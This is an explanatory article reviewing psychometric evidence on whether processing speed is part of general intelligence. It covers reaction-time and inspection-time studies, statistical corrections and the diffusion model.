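# Is processing speed a core component of general intelligence?

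## What general intelligence and processing speed mean

General intelligence, or g, is a statistical factor that captures what people's scores on different mental tests have in common. Processing speed is how quickly a person completes simple mental operations, such as pressing a button when a light comes on or deciding whether two strings of letters match. People who are quick at such tasks tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, even when the test problems look nothing like the speed tasks. Psychologists have argued about the reason since the late nineteenth century. Some think faster processing produces higher intelligence, while others think speed and test scores both depend on something else, such as the control of attention.

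### Why test scores correlate, and how g comes out of them

People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do better than average on number puzzles and tests of memory for shapes. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and it holds for cognitive tasks in general, according to *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* (Mashburn, Barnett and Engle, 2023). In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the classic explanation, that one general ability contributes to performance on every test.

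Researchers estimate that common element with factor analysis. The analyst starts with the correlations between every pair of tests and examines how well a single unobserved quantity, or latent variable, could reproduce them. A test's loading on g is its estimated correlation with g. If g were the only thing two tests shared, their correlation would equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 would correlate at 0.40. Software adjusts the loadings until these products match the observed correlations as closely as possible. When some tests correlate more strongly than g alone predicts, as two memory tests usually do, the analyst adds another factor for that group.

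In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023), the psychologist Kevin McGrew applied this method to 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. The loadings on g ran from 0.25 to 0.86, and 35 of the 46 were at least 0.50. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance (the spread in people's scores) that g accounts for, so g explained about 6% of the variance on the test with the lowest loading and 74% on the test with the highest. Averaged over a whole battery of tests, the share is 40 to 50% according to the psychologist Ian Deary in The Psychologist, and 30 to 70% according to Kyllonen, writing for the OECD.

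McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, write that researchers often confuse psychometric g, the statistical factor calculated from test scores, with theoretical g, whatever in the brain produces that factor. The factor can be real as a statistical pattern even though its origin is unknown, and it may not have a single cause. According to mutualism theory, separate abilities help one another grow during development and so become correlated. According to process overlap theory, different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. McGrew and colleagues compare g on such views to an engine's horsepower, which is a useful summary of how fuel, ignition and cooling work together but is not itself a part of the engine. If g is like that, speed could contribute to it, but it would be a mistake to look for a single "g" in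 the brain and ask whether it consists of speed.

### Where speed sits among the abilities

Most psychologists now arrange mental abilities in three levels, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Narrow skills are at the bottom, broad abilities are in the middle, and general intelligence (g) is at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving new problems that cannot be answered from learned knowledge), verbal knowledge and working memory (holding information in mind while working on it).

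Horn and Carroll disagreed about g, although Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory carries both their names. McGrew, who worked with both men, reports that each was unhappy with the impression that they had agreed on one theory. Carroll put g at the top of his hierarchy, with speed below it, though he conceded that g might turn out to be a "mathematical artifact". Horn regarded g as a statistical abstraction and left it out, so in his theory there is no general ability for speed to be a component of. Raymond Cattell replaced g with a handful of capacities at the most general level, one of which was speed.

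The model contains two speed abilities. Clerical speed is the ability to do simple, repetitive mental work quickly, and reaction and decision speed is the ability to make very simple judgements about items that appear one at a time, in the definitions that Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Cognitive Ability Construct Definitions*, compiled. The common measures are these:

| Measure | What the person does | What the tester records | Ability |
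|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual speed | Compares symbols or searches for them, often on paper | Items finished in a fixed time | Clerical speed |
| Simple reaction time | Makes the one possible response to a signal | Time from signal to response | Reaction and decision speed |
| Choice reaction time | Picks the response that matches the signal | Time from signal to response | Reaction and decision speed |
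| Inspection time | Makes an easy perceptual judgement, such as which of two lines is longer, with no hurry to answer | Shortest display time at which the answers are reliable | Reaction and decision speed |

Many authors use "processing speed" to mean only clerical speed, so it matters which measure a study used. Goecke, Schmitz and Wilhelm (2021), in *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability*, point out that the two speed factors may largely reflect a difference in method, because one set of tasks comes from pencil-and-paper testing and the other from computerised experiments.

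Most laboratory measures of speed are elementary cognitive tasks, which are so easy that almost everyone gets them right and people differ mainly in how long they take. Even these tasks are not pure measures of speed. Goecke and colleagues note that a person doing one has to pay attention, take in the stimulus, keep the instructions in mind, and then prepare and make a movement. A slow response could come from any of those steps.

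There is good statistical reason to treat speed as a separate ability. In McGrew's analysis of 46 tests, several timed tests still correlated with one another after he had separated out g. Crossing out pairs of pictures had a loading of 0.79 on the separate speed factor, and matching numbers by eye had a loading of 0.68. The model is usually drawn with an arrow from g to speed, which is the opposite of the theory that speed produces intelligence. Factor analysis can show how much variance speed tests share with other tests, but it cannot test the direction of that arrow.

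### Reading a correlation

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. Faster people have shorter reaction times, so a negative correlation between reaction time and test scores means that faster people tend to score higher. The same finding appears as a positive correlation if researchers convert times into speeds.

Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other would account for. This is not the fraction of intelligence that consists of speed. If choice reaction time correlates with intelligence at −0.49, the shared variance is about 24%. At −0.24, which Goecke and colleagues cite as the mean across 172 studies of elementary tasks, it is about 6%.

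Two problems can make an observed correlation smaller than the true one. One is unreliable measurement. If a test's reliability is the correlation it would have with a repeat of itself, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

The other problem is a restricted sample. Where everyone is of similar ability, there is little variation for speed to go along with. If the spread of ability in the sample is a fraction u of the spread in the population, the correlation r shrinks to

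ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

Suppose reaction time and intelligence correlate at −0.30 in the whole population. At a selective college where the spread of intelligence is two-thirds as wide, the correlation would be about −0.20. If the reaction-time test had a reliability of 0.6 and the intelligence measure 0.9, researchers there would observe a correlation of about −0.15, half the population value.

Researchers can reverse this arithmetic to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate is only as accurate as the reliabilities and spreads they use. Spearman's 1904 study illustrates the risk. He found small to moderate correlations between mental ability and the ability to tell apart similar sensations, corrected them for unreliability, and concluded that general discrimination and general intelligence correspond almost perfectly. He withdrew the claim within a few years and later returned to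 it. Deary, Bell and colleagues defend it in *Sensory discrimination and intelligence* as a hypothesis worth testing, because a weak correlation with any single sensory test does not refute a claim about what many such tests share.

### From Galton to Wissler

The English scientist Francis Galton recorded reaction times in the 1880s, along with physical traits and the results of sensory tests, but he gave reaction times no special importance. The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell (not Raymond Cattell) took up the approach. In *Mental Tests and Measurements* (1890), he proposed ten tests that would take about an hour, from the squeeze of a hand to the number of letters a person could repeat after one hearing. Reaction time to a sound was the sixth. Because Cattell considered a reaction "essentially reflex", he added the time needed to name colours as a measure of something more purely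 mental. In remarks printed with the article, Galton advised comparing all such measures with an independent estimate of the person's powers.

Early results suggested a link between processing speed and intelligence. Mashburn and colleagues describe an 1894 study in which J. A. Gilbert tested more than 1,100 children aged 6 to 17 and asked their teachers to rate them as bright, average or dull. Among children of the same age, simple reaction time separated the three groups better than any of his other tests.

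In *The Correlation of Mental and Physical Tests*, Clark Wissler (1901) compared Columbia College students' grades with their results on tests by his teacher, Cattell. Across 227 students, reaction time correlated with class standing at −0.02. Speed at crossing out every letter A on a page correlated with class standing at −0.09, and the tests of quickness hardly correlated with one another. Marks in Latin and Greek, however, correlated with each other at 0.75, and marks in mathematics and rhetoric at 0.51. Wissler wrote that the tests gave reason to doubt that general ability exists. This conclusion is odd, because his table of marks contains the kind of pattern that Spearman would explain three years later by a general ability.

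The study had flaws that would hide a modest correlation. All the students had passed an entrance examination, which restricted the range of ability in the sample, though Wissler considered the group's homogeneity a strength. Each reaction time was the average of only three to five trials, and the study used grades as its measure of intelligence. On the assumptions of the example above, a true correlation of −0.30 would have appeared as about −0.15, barely outside the margin of error around zero for 227 cases (roughly ±0.13). A much stronger correlation would probably have shown up, so the result does count against the hope that a few quick measurements could reveal a person's general ability.

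Psychologists took it as a more general failure. Cattell moved on to other interests, and the more complex tests of Alfred Binet and his successors predicted school performance better. Behaviourists, who came to dominate experimental psychology, had little interest in reaction times. Interest revived in the 1950s and 1960s, when information theory suggested that the earlier studies had measured the wrong thing. Hick's work on choices among several signals, and Roth's 1964 study of how such choices relate to intelligence, pointed to the extra time a person needs as the number of possible signals grows.

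### Four meanings of "core component"

People who call speed a core component of intelligence may have any of these claims in mind:

- Speed is a correlate of g. Faster people tend to have higher g, whatever the reason.
- Speed is a cause of g. Making someone faster would raise their g. Goecke and colleagues describe one proposed route, in which faster processing leaves more time to refresh items in memory before they fade. Carroll leaned the other way and suggested that g might reflect something biological that influences how fast people process information.
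- Speed is part of the definition. Whoever defines intelligence has decided to count it.
- Speed is something intelligence cannot do without. A slow enough mind would not be intelligent, however good its answers.

Wissler's data illustrate the differences between a correlate, a cause, a part and an indispensable part. Students' gymnasium grades correlated with their average marks at 0.53, far more strongly than any mental test did, yet those grades depended mainly on regular attendance. The gymnasium grade is a correlate of academic success, most likely because conscientious students attend everything. There is little reason to call it a cause, since extra hours in the gymnasium would probably not improve anyone's Latin. The college decides whether it is part of academic standing, and including it would not change what anyone learned. It is not indispensable, because a student excused from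 exercise for medical reasons could still come top in every other subject.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats speed as core to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by definition. It adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model into ten "core cognitive components", including speed, each worth 10% of a total score. The equal weights are meant to favour breadth, not to measure how much each component contributes to thinking. Between OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 and its GPT-5 of 2025, the total rose from 27% to 57%, while the contribution of speed stayed at 3%. Only a score of 100% counts as AGI in the paper, so a system must also be fast to meet this definition.

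A superintelligence is an intellect that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Writers such as Vernor Vinge and Nick Bostrom described one form of it as a mind like a human's that runs much faster, which revived the old question of whether speed is part of intelligence. If people use such definitions to judge which machines are dangerous, it matters whether speed produces ability or merely tends to accompany it in humans.

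## Correlations of reaction time and inspection time with g

Psychologists have tested whether faster people have higher g mainly by measuring reaction time and inspection time. Both measures correlate with intelligence-test scores, but the size of the correlation depends a good deal on who takes part and on whether researchers correct the figure.

### The Hick task

Much of the modern work on reaction time uses a task based on the 1952 study of choices among several signals by the British psychologist William Hick. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen built the best-known version. It is a panel with a "home" key near the bottom and eight buttons in a semicircle around it, each with a small light. One trial goes like this:

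1. The person holds down the home key with a finger.
2. A warning tone sounds.
3. One of the lights comes on.
4. The person lifts the finger from the home key and presses the button next to the light.

Reaction time is the time from the light coming on to the finger lifting, and movement time is the time from the finger lifting to the button press. The experimenter varies how many of the lights might come on, typically one, two, four or eight.

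Reaction time rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of possible lights doubles. Hick's law expresses this as

RT = a + b·log₂(n)

where n is the number of equally likely lights. The intercept, a, is the reaction time with only one possible light, since log₂(1) is 0. It covers seeing the light and starting to move. The slope, b, is the extra time for each doubling. The quantity log₂(n) is the information in the signal, measured in bits, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Hick himself used log(n + 1), but more recent work uses the version above, according to *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes*.

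*Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* cites slopes of 30 to 40 milliseconds per bit. Someone with an intercept of 300 milliseconds and a slope of 35 would take 300 milliseconds to respond with one light, 335 with two, 370 with four and 405 with eight. Someone with the same intercept and a slope of 50 would take 450 milliseconds with eight. Both are equally quick when there is nothing to decide, but the first gains about 29 bits of information per second and the second gains 20.

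The slope attracted researchers because it seemed to separate thinking from seeing and moving. The Dutch physiologist Frans Donders had tried something similar in 1868, when he subtracted people's simple reaction times from their choice reaction times and took the remainder as the time for the purely mental part (Jensen, 2006, *Clocking the mind*). If that logic holds for the Hick task, intelligence should correlate with the slope and not with the intercept. Roth (1964) found a correlation of −0.39 between the slope and test scores, so people with higher scores tended to slow less as the number of lights grew.

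Later studies did not support the theory. *Reductionism and intelligence* (Deary, 1996) reports that average reaction time, movement time and the variability of a person's responses all correlated with test scores at least as strongly as the slope did. Few of these correlations exceeded 0.2 to 0.3 in size. Even simple reaction time, which involves no choice, correlated more strongly with test scores than the slope did.

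Part of the problem is statistical, because researchers estimate the slope and the intercept from the same few averages, so an error in one tends to produce the opposite error in the other. If a person's average on the one-light trials is 20 milliseconds too slow by chance, a straight line through the averages for one, two, four and eight lights will have an intercept 14 milliseconds too high and a slope 6 milliseconds too low, which is a large error in a slope of 35. Jensen blamed this built-in negative correlation for the slope's poor results, according to *An Investigation of the Slope Parameters of Reaction Times and P3 Latencies*, which is about a memory task whose slopes have the same problem.

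The subtraction may also fail to isolate one mental process. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2015), in *Decomposing the relationship between mental speed and mental abilities*, gave 40 people the Hick task and two other elementary cognitive tasks while recording their brain activity. The easier and harder conditions differed in several components of processing, so a slope may reflect more than one of them.

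Jensen also emphasised that reaction time correlates more strongly with IQ as the number of lights increases. Longstreth (1984), in *Jensen's reaction-time investigations of intelligence*, reviewed Jensen's studies and concluded that neither this claim nor the one about the slope was warranted. Some of the objections concerned the apparatus. Because the lights are spread across a panel, reaction time depends partly on where a person is looking. People can also lift their finger from the home key as soon as any light appears and decide where to move it on the way, so that part of the decision time is counted as movement time.

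Practice can also distort the slope. In *Procedural effects on performance on the Hick paradigm*, 122 people each did one of six versions of the task, which differed in the layout of the lights and in whether the number of lights increased, decreased or varied randomly. The order of the trials changed the slope. For instance, if everyone does the eight-light trials last, they have had the most practice by then, and the slope comes out too flat.

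These objections weaken the evidence from the slope more than the evidence from average reaction time. Researchers can drop the home key and have people rest their fingers on the response keys, as Schubert and colleagues did partly to address Longstreth's criticisms. Some of the strongest correlations between reaction time and intelligence come from a task of this kind.

### Reaction time in representative samples

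Deary, Der and Ford (2001) measured the reaction times of 900 people aged about 56 from the Glasgow area. In the simple task, people pressed a button whenever a zero appeared on a screen. In the four-choice task, they pressed whichever of four numbered buttons matched the digit shown. They also took the first part of the Alice Heim 4 (AH4), an intelligence test with 65 verbal and numerical problems. Test scores correlated at −0.31 with simple reaction time and −0.49 with four-choice reaction time.

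In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) used the same box and test with 2,196 people from the same long-running study, in three groups aged about 30, 50 and 69. The oldest group came from the original sample, but the other two were an independent check. The correlations ran from −0.27 to −0.32 for simple reaction time and from −0.44 to −0.53 for four-choice reaction time. When Der and Deary pooled the three groups, the four-choice correlation strengthened to −0.58 because older people are slower and score lower on average. Studies that mix ages can therefore exaggerate the link between reaction time and intelligence.

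These results support one of Jensen's claims, that choice reaction time correlates more strongly with intelligence than simple reaction time does. Measurement error explains about a quarter of the difference among the 50-year-olds. The simple task had a retest reliability of 0.67, against 0.92 for both the four-choice task and the AH4. Correcting for this would change the correlation with intelligence from −0.30 to −0.38 for the simple task and from −0.47 to −0.51 for the four-choice task.

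The same data give an idea of why slopes do badly. The difference between a person's four-choice and simple times is a rough stand-in for the slope. Among the 50-year-olds, the standard deviations of the two times were 93 and 97 milliseconds. If the two times correlated with each other at 0.6, which is an assumption, the difference between them would correlate with test scores at

(−0.47 × 93 + 0.30 × 97) / √(93² + 97² − 2 × 0.6 × 93 × 97) ≈ −0.17.

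The subtraction removes much of what the two times have in common, including whatever makes both correlate with intelligence. It leaves the measurement errors in, so the reliability of the difference would be only about 0.5.

A correlation coefficient describes a relation well only if the relation is roughly a straight line. Der and Deary found that the relation between intelligence and reaction time was nearly straight for four-choice reaction time, but for simple reaction time it was steeper among people with lower intelligence scores. Hardly anyone's simple reaction time averaged under about 200 milliseconds, so high scorers bunched together near that limit, while low scorers ranged from quick to very slow. A single figure such as −0.30 therefore overstates how much simple reaction time distinguishes one high scorer from another.

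Most other studies have found weaker correlations. The average of −0.24 that Goecke and colleagues cite comes from Sheppard and Vernon's *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (2008), which covers 172 studies with 53,542 participants and many kinds of speed measure. For reaction time, its averages ranged from −0.22 with one possible response to −0.40 with eight. In Doebler and Scheffler's 2016 meta-analysis of the Hick task, the correlations had absolute values of at most 0.28. *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*, which covers 3,767 people, is mainly about why slow responses predict intelligence better than fast ones, but it also reports a correlation of −0.28 for average responses.

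Small samples make single studies hard to trust. Der and Deary re-examined Sheppard and Vernon's data and found that the individual correlations for reaction time ranged from −0.65 to +0.06. The 93 adult samples averaged −0.29, and half of them had 73 people or fewer. In samples of 73, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.11. The actual standard deviation was 0.16, so the studies probably also differed in other ways, such as the apparatus or the range of ability.

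The Scottish correlations are probably stronger than the rest largely because many of the other studies used university students, who vary less in ability than the general population. If a sample had only two-thirds of the population's spread of ability, a population correlation of −0.49 would shrink to about −0.35. Unreliable measurement could reduce it further. The Scottish correlations may also be somewhat high because people had only ten minutes for the 65 problems of the AH4, so their scores depended partly on how fast they worked.

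*Characterising and differentiating cognitive and motor speed in older adults* (2024) found the same pattern in a British birth cohort. Intelligence was related to reaction time, and more closely to choice than to simple reaction time. It was less closely related to performance on a letter-cancellation test, in which people search a page and cross out certain letters. In 1901, Wissler had found almost no relation between a similar test and students' grades. Measures of processing speed evidently differ in how well they predict intelligence, even when all the tasks are easy.

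### Inspection time

Reaction time includes movement time, and it depends on how cautious a person is, since anyone can respond faster by accepting more mistakes. Inspection time avoids both problems. James McKeen Cattell used an early form of it in the 1880s, when he flashed colours, letters and words at people and recorded how long a display each person needed. Deary notes that two porters, whom Cattell called "rather obtuse", needed three times as long as educated people to read a word. However, Wissler used reaction time when he tested Cattell's students at Columbia, and inspection time fell out of use.

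Douglas Vickers and his colleagues devised the modern task around 1970. It uses two vertical lines joined at the top, like the Greek letter pi with one leg much longer than the other. In *The Lothian Birth Cohort 1936*, a long-term study of Scots born in that year, the legs were 5 and 2.5 centimetres long and a trial went as follows:

1. A small cross appears on the screen for half a second, and the screen then goes blank for 0.8 seconds.
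2. The two lines appear very briefly.
3. A jumble of vertical lines, the mask, covers them, so that the person cannot go on reading the answer from a lingering image.
4. The person indicates which line was longer, taking as long as they like.

The experimenter repeats this with many display times. In some versions, such as the one in *On the Locus of the Practice Effect in Sustained Attention Tests*, the computer adjusts the display time according to the person's accuracy to find the shortest one they can manage. Inspection time is the display time at which someone reaches a set level of accuracy, often between 75% and 90%. In *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence*, inspection time averaged about 50 milliseconds and correlated at −0.34 with a difficult test of fluid reasoning.

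The inspection time score is a display time, so response speed does not affect it and people gain nothing by trading accuracy for speed. Almost nobody makes a mistake when the lines stay on the screen, so errors at short display times should come from not taking in the figure quickly enough.

Early studies overestimated the correlation between inspection time and IQ. In the 1970s Nettelbeck and Lally found correlations of −0.8 to −0.9 with a set of non-verbal IQ tests, and an early review of nine studies put the figure near −0.8. Correlations that high would make inspection time almost as good as an IQ test. But the samples were tiny and often mixed people with and without intellectual disabilities, which widened the range of ability and inflated the correlation. Nettelbeck's 1987 review excluded those studies and found an average correlation of −0.35 among 439 young adults in the remaining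 16.

Grudnik and Kranzler (2001) carried out a larger meta-analysis, with more than 4,100 people. The average correlation with IQ was −0.30 as observed and −0.51 after correction for unreliable measurement and restricted samples. They also calculated corrected figures for particular groups of studies:

| Studies | Corrected correlation with IQ |
|---|---|
| All | −0.51 |
| Adults | −0.51 |
| Children | −0.44 |
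| Visual tasks | −0.49 |
| Auditory tasks | −0.58 |

The difference between adults and children was not statistically significant. The auditory result rules out sharp eyesight as the reason for the correlation, because people do that version of the task by ear.

It is less certain that inspection time is related to g in particular. In a 1989 meta-analysis that Deary describes, its average correlation before correction was −0.45 with non-verbal IQ and only −0.18 with verbal IQ. Verbal tests are usually good measures of g, so a measure that tracked g alone should have correlated more strongly with them. Part of the correlation with IQ may reflect a narrower ability used in non-verbal tests, many of which involve working quickly with shapes and patterns.

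### What the correction assumes

A correlation of −0.30 means that inspection time and IQ share 9% of their variance, and −0.51 means they share 26%, so much depends on whether the correction is sound. The correction adjusts first for unreliable measurement and then for the restricted spread of ability in the samples. If, for example, inspection time had a reliability of 0.8 and the IQ tests 0.9, the first adjustment would turn −0.30 into about −0.35. For the second to bring it to −0.51, the standard deviation of IQ in the samples would have to be less than 10 points, about 64% of the population's 15. If it were 12 points, or 80%, the corrected correlation would be about −0.43.

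With these figures, the second step accounts for most of the correction, and it assumes that a relation found among students continues unchanged among people of lower ability. The Scottish data show that this assumption is false for simple reaction time. The formula could therefore give a correlation that is too low or too high, because a steeper relation at lower scores would strengthen the true correlation and a wider scatter would weaken it.

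The first step assumes that measurement errors are random. A person who misunderstands the instructions makes the same mistake throughout, and the correction would treat this as a real difference in speed.

The observed correlation indicates how well a real inspection-time test predicts a real IQ score in samples like those studied, while the corrected correlation estimates the relationship for perfect tests in the whole population. Papers do not always distinguish the two. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* (2026) gives the correlation as about 0.5, citing Grudnik and Kranzler, and calls it surprising that such a low-level measure is so strongly related to abstract tests, but the observed correlation of −0.30 is less surprising.

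The four-choice reaction time results from Scotland give the correction some support, because the correlation was −0.49 in a representative sample without any correction. But they come from a different task, so they cannot confirm the exact figure for inspection time.

### Tricks, motivation and practice

Some psychologists accepted the correlation but doubted that it had anything to do with quick perception. Michael Howe suggested in 1988 that motivation, confidence or attentiveness might explain it. Others thought that intelligent people might find a trick for doing the task or learn any new task faster. On these views, a short inspection time is a result of intelligence rather than a component of it.

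The best-known trick relies on apparent motion. When the mask replaces the figure, the shorter line can seem to grow, so people who notice this can choose the other side without having seen the lines clearly. If intelligent people did better because they discovered the trick, the correlation should disappear among people who do not use it. In 1993, Chaiken and Young found that the correlation was stronger among people who did not use the trick (about −0.56) than among those who did (−0.21). In Grudnik and Kranzler's meta-analysis, the corrected figures were −0.77 and −0.60. Both are stronger than the overall −0.51, presumably because only some of the studies separated the two groups, so the difference between them is more informative than their size. That difference suggests that the trick weakens the correlation, probably because people who use it are no longer doing the intended task.

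Eisma and de Winter (2020), in *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task?*, offer a simpler explanation of why people who see illusions sometimes do better. Seeing the illusion may just have been a sign that a person had understood where to look. In their first experiment, 147 engineering students got brief instructions and no practice. Those who reported a flash of brightness on the side of the shorter line were right on 80% of trials, against 72% for those who saw no illusion. They then tested 159 new students with clearer instructions, practice trials and thicker lines. Accuracy at the longest display time rose from 86% to 99%, and students who saw illusions no longer had an advantage.

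Motivation is an unlikely explanation for the correlation between inspection time and IQ. Deary describes an experiment by Larson, Saccuzzo and Brown, who tested more than 100 college students and promised some of them up to $20 if they did better than on their first visit. The correlation was the same with and without the reward. This does not rule out large differences in effort outside the laboratory, where people may care less. In another study, of 68 people, adjusting for personality and temperament hardly changed the correlation.

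The evidence on practice is mixed. Nettelbeck and Vita tested children repeatedly and saw the correlation fall from about −0.5 to nearly zero, as would be expected if bright children merely learned the task sooner. By the end, though, most of the children were relying on apparent motion. In a different sample, Chaiken found that the correlation strengthened from −0.35 in the first session to −0.50 in the second. There is also evidence against the idea that intelligent people do better at anything new. Raz, Willerman and Yama gave people a difficult, unfamiliar listening task that did not depend on brief presentation, and although performance varied, it was unrelated to IQ. Deary's laboratory found a similar pattern in vision. The ability to spot a small square that appeared a fraction of a second after 49 others correlated with intelligence at 0.43, while sensitivity to faint contrasts hardly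 correlated with it. Time pressure on perception therefore seems to contribute to the correlation with intelligence.

The possibility that some people misunderstand the instructions is harder to dismiss. Some students in Eisma and de Winter's first experiment thought they were supposed to compare lines in the mask, and apparently never noticed the figure before it. These were master's students at a technical university, so the same confusion could easily have affected studies of children or old people. Eisma and de Winter think it plausible that part of the correlation arises because people with higher IQs are more likely to understand the task. In their second experiment, accuracy correlated at only 0.18 with a short reasoning test, but this is hard to interpret because the students were all of fairly high ability and the test had just 12 problems. The first experiment included no intelligence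 test, so we can't tell whether the clearer instructions lowered the correlation.

Inspection time does not depend on how fast people respond, but it does depend on attention, because they must be ready at the right instant. The students had learned not to blink until the figure had gone. Those who blinked at the wrong moments made more errors overall, although they hardly ever blinked while the figure was showing.

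### What correlations of this size allow and rule out

A correlation of about 0.5 is large enough to matter in a population but too small to predict one person's IQ accurately. Among the 50-year-olds in Der and Deary's study, the average four-choice reaction time was 623 milliseconds. The best guess for someone who averaged 530 milliseconds would be about 107 on an IQ scale. The margin of error is roughly 26 points either way, only slightly less than the 29 points for a guess made without the reaction time. The faster of two people picked at random has the higher IQ about two times in three if the correlation between speed and IQ is 0.5, and about three times in five if it is 0.3.

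These figures show that g is not the same thing as speed on any one of these tasks. If it were, the correlation would be close to 1 after correction for unreliability, but even the generous estimates for inspection time leave about three-quarters of the variance unexplained. The figures also show that speed on simple tasks is related to intelligence, contrary to what many psychologists concluded from Wissler's study. The correlations come from tests of thousands of people, so chance cannot explain them.

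What many speed tasks have in common could correlate more strongly with g than any single task does. If ten tasks each correlated at 0.3 with g and at 0.3 with one another, their total score would correlate with g at about 0.49, because the effects specific to each task would partly cancel out. Schubert and colleagues cite correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 that Jensen reported between sets of speed measures and sets of ability tests. Jensen used canonical correlation, which weights the measures to make the correlation as high as possible, so it tends to overstate the link, especially in small samples.

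The size of a correlation also doesn't show what causes it. If the −0.47 correlation among the Scottish 50-year-olds came entirely from speed raising ability, making someone 93 milliseconds faster would add about 7 points to their IQ. If it came entirely from something else that affects both, such as the ability to sustain attention, the same gain in speed would add nothing.

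## Which part of a reaction time goes with intelligence

An average reaction time includes several steps, from seeing the signal to moving a finger, and also depends on how cautious the person is. Its correlation with intelligence could come from any of these. Psychologists separate them mainly by fitting a mathematical model to a person's response times and errors, or by timing the brain's electrical activity between the signal and the response.

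### The diffusion model

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced the diffusion model in 1978. It describes quick decisions between two answers, such as whether a grid contains more black dots or more white ones. In the model, a decision goes like this:

1. The person takes in the stimulus.
2. Evidence begins to build up. The running total starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, which are a distance a apart.
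3. The total moves towards the correct boundary at an average rate v, the drift rate, while random noise of size s pushes it back and forth.
4. When the total reaches a boundary, the person gives that answer, which is sometimes the wrong one because of the noise.

The time for seeing the stimulus and making the movement is called non-decision time. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, because a person with widely spaced boundaries waits for more evidence. If the total starts exactly halfway between them, so that the person does not favour either answer, then

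accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/2v) · tanh(va/2s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, so when the evidence is strong compared with the noise, the mean decision time is close to a/2v, the distance to the boundary divided by the drift rate. The mean reaction time is the mean decision time plus the non-decision time.

Suppose that three people do the same task and that s is 0.1:

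| Person | Drift rate (v) | Boundary separation (a) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 0.12 | 92% | 0.25 seconds |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.12 | 97% | 0.19 seconds |
| Cara | 0.2 | 0.08 | 83% | 0.13 seconds |

Ben is better at the task than Ann because he is both faster and more accurate. Cara is the fastest, so a psychologist who looked only at reaction times would rank her first. But she gathers evidence no better than Ann does. She decides on less evidence than Ann and makes twice as many mistakes.

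Researchers work backwards from a person's results to the drift rate. Solving the two equations for v gives

v = s · √(L · tanh(L/2) / 2T)

where T is the mean decision time and L is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Nobody can observe T directly, because every reaction time also includes non-decision time. The simplest method gets around this by using the variance of a person's reaction times, which a constant non-decision time does not affect. More elaborate methods fit the whole distribution of correct and incorrect responses. Errors carry much of the information, so the estimates are less certain for tasks that almost everyone gets right.

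The model may explain why the slope in the Hick task, which was supposed to isolate the time for choosing among the lights, predicts intelligence so poorly. *The relationship between mental speed and mental abilities* (Schubert, 2016) reports that in the 40-person study by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, going from two possible lights to four lengthened non-decision time but hardly changed drift rate. When people matched letters in an easier and a harder way, only drift rate changed. If drift rate is the part that goes with intelligence, the Hick slope mostly measures something else. However, the sample was small, and the model is designed for choices between two answers, not four.

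### How strongly drift rate correlates with intelligence

*Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (Schubert and Frischkorn, 2020) reports that several studies found correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 between drift rate and intelligence. These are far higher than those usually found for reaction time. Drift rate is the only part of the model that has correlated consistently with mental ability across different tasks and samples. More intelligent people do not seem to be generally faster at taking in a stimulus or moving a finger. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence across Different* reports a different pattern for age, with caution and non-decision time increasing as people get older but no general decline in drift rate.

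In one of the studies with high correlations, Schmiedek and colleagues (2007) gave people a set of choice reaction tasks and estimated what their drift rates on the tasks had in common. This common factor predicted reasoning and working memory better than caution or non-decision time did. The length of the slow tail of a person's reaction times, which drift rate strongly affects, also predicted both abilities well.

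Drift rates have much in common across tasks. In a 2016 study that Schubert and Frischkorn describe, a common factor accounted for an average of 44% of the variation in drift rates, while caution and non-decision time depended more on the task. *Childhood Material Hardship Linked to Adolescent Neurocognition* gives typical loadings of 0.50 to 0.80 on such a factor, which correspond to 25% to 64% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance depends on the kind of material. Lerche and colleagues found in 2020 that drift rates have both general and domain-specific relations with intelligence.

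Other studies have found much weaker correlations. Leite (2009) found no evidence that IQ was related to drift rate when people judged the brightness of displays or told letters apart. Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues had 916 people in Berlin and Basel judge whether grids contained more black or more white dots (*A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, 2017). Drift rate correlated with working memory at only 0.24 for easy grids and 0.28 for hard ones.

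A common factor usually correlates more strongly with intelligence than a single task does, but this explains only part of the gap. If one task's drift rate loaded 0.66 on the common factor (the square root of 0.44), and the factor correlated at 0.75 with intelligence, that drift rate should correlate with intelligence at about 0.50. The correlations from Berlin and Basel are about half that. Most of the participants were students, which may have restricted the range of ability, and the study measured working memory instead of intelligence. But it had a large sample and an analysis plan fixed in advance, while some of the highest correlations come from studies without these safeguards. Dutilh and colleagues raise the possibility of selective reporting in this literature.

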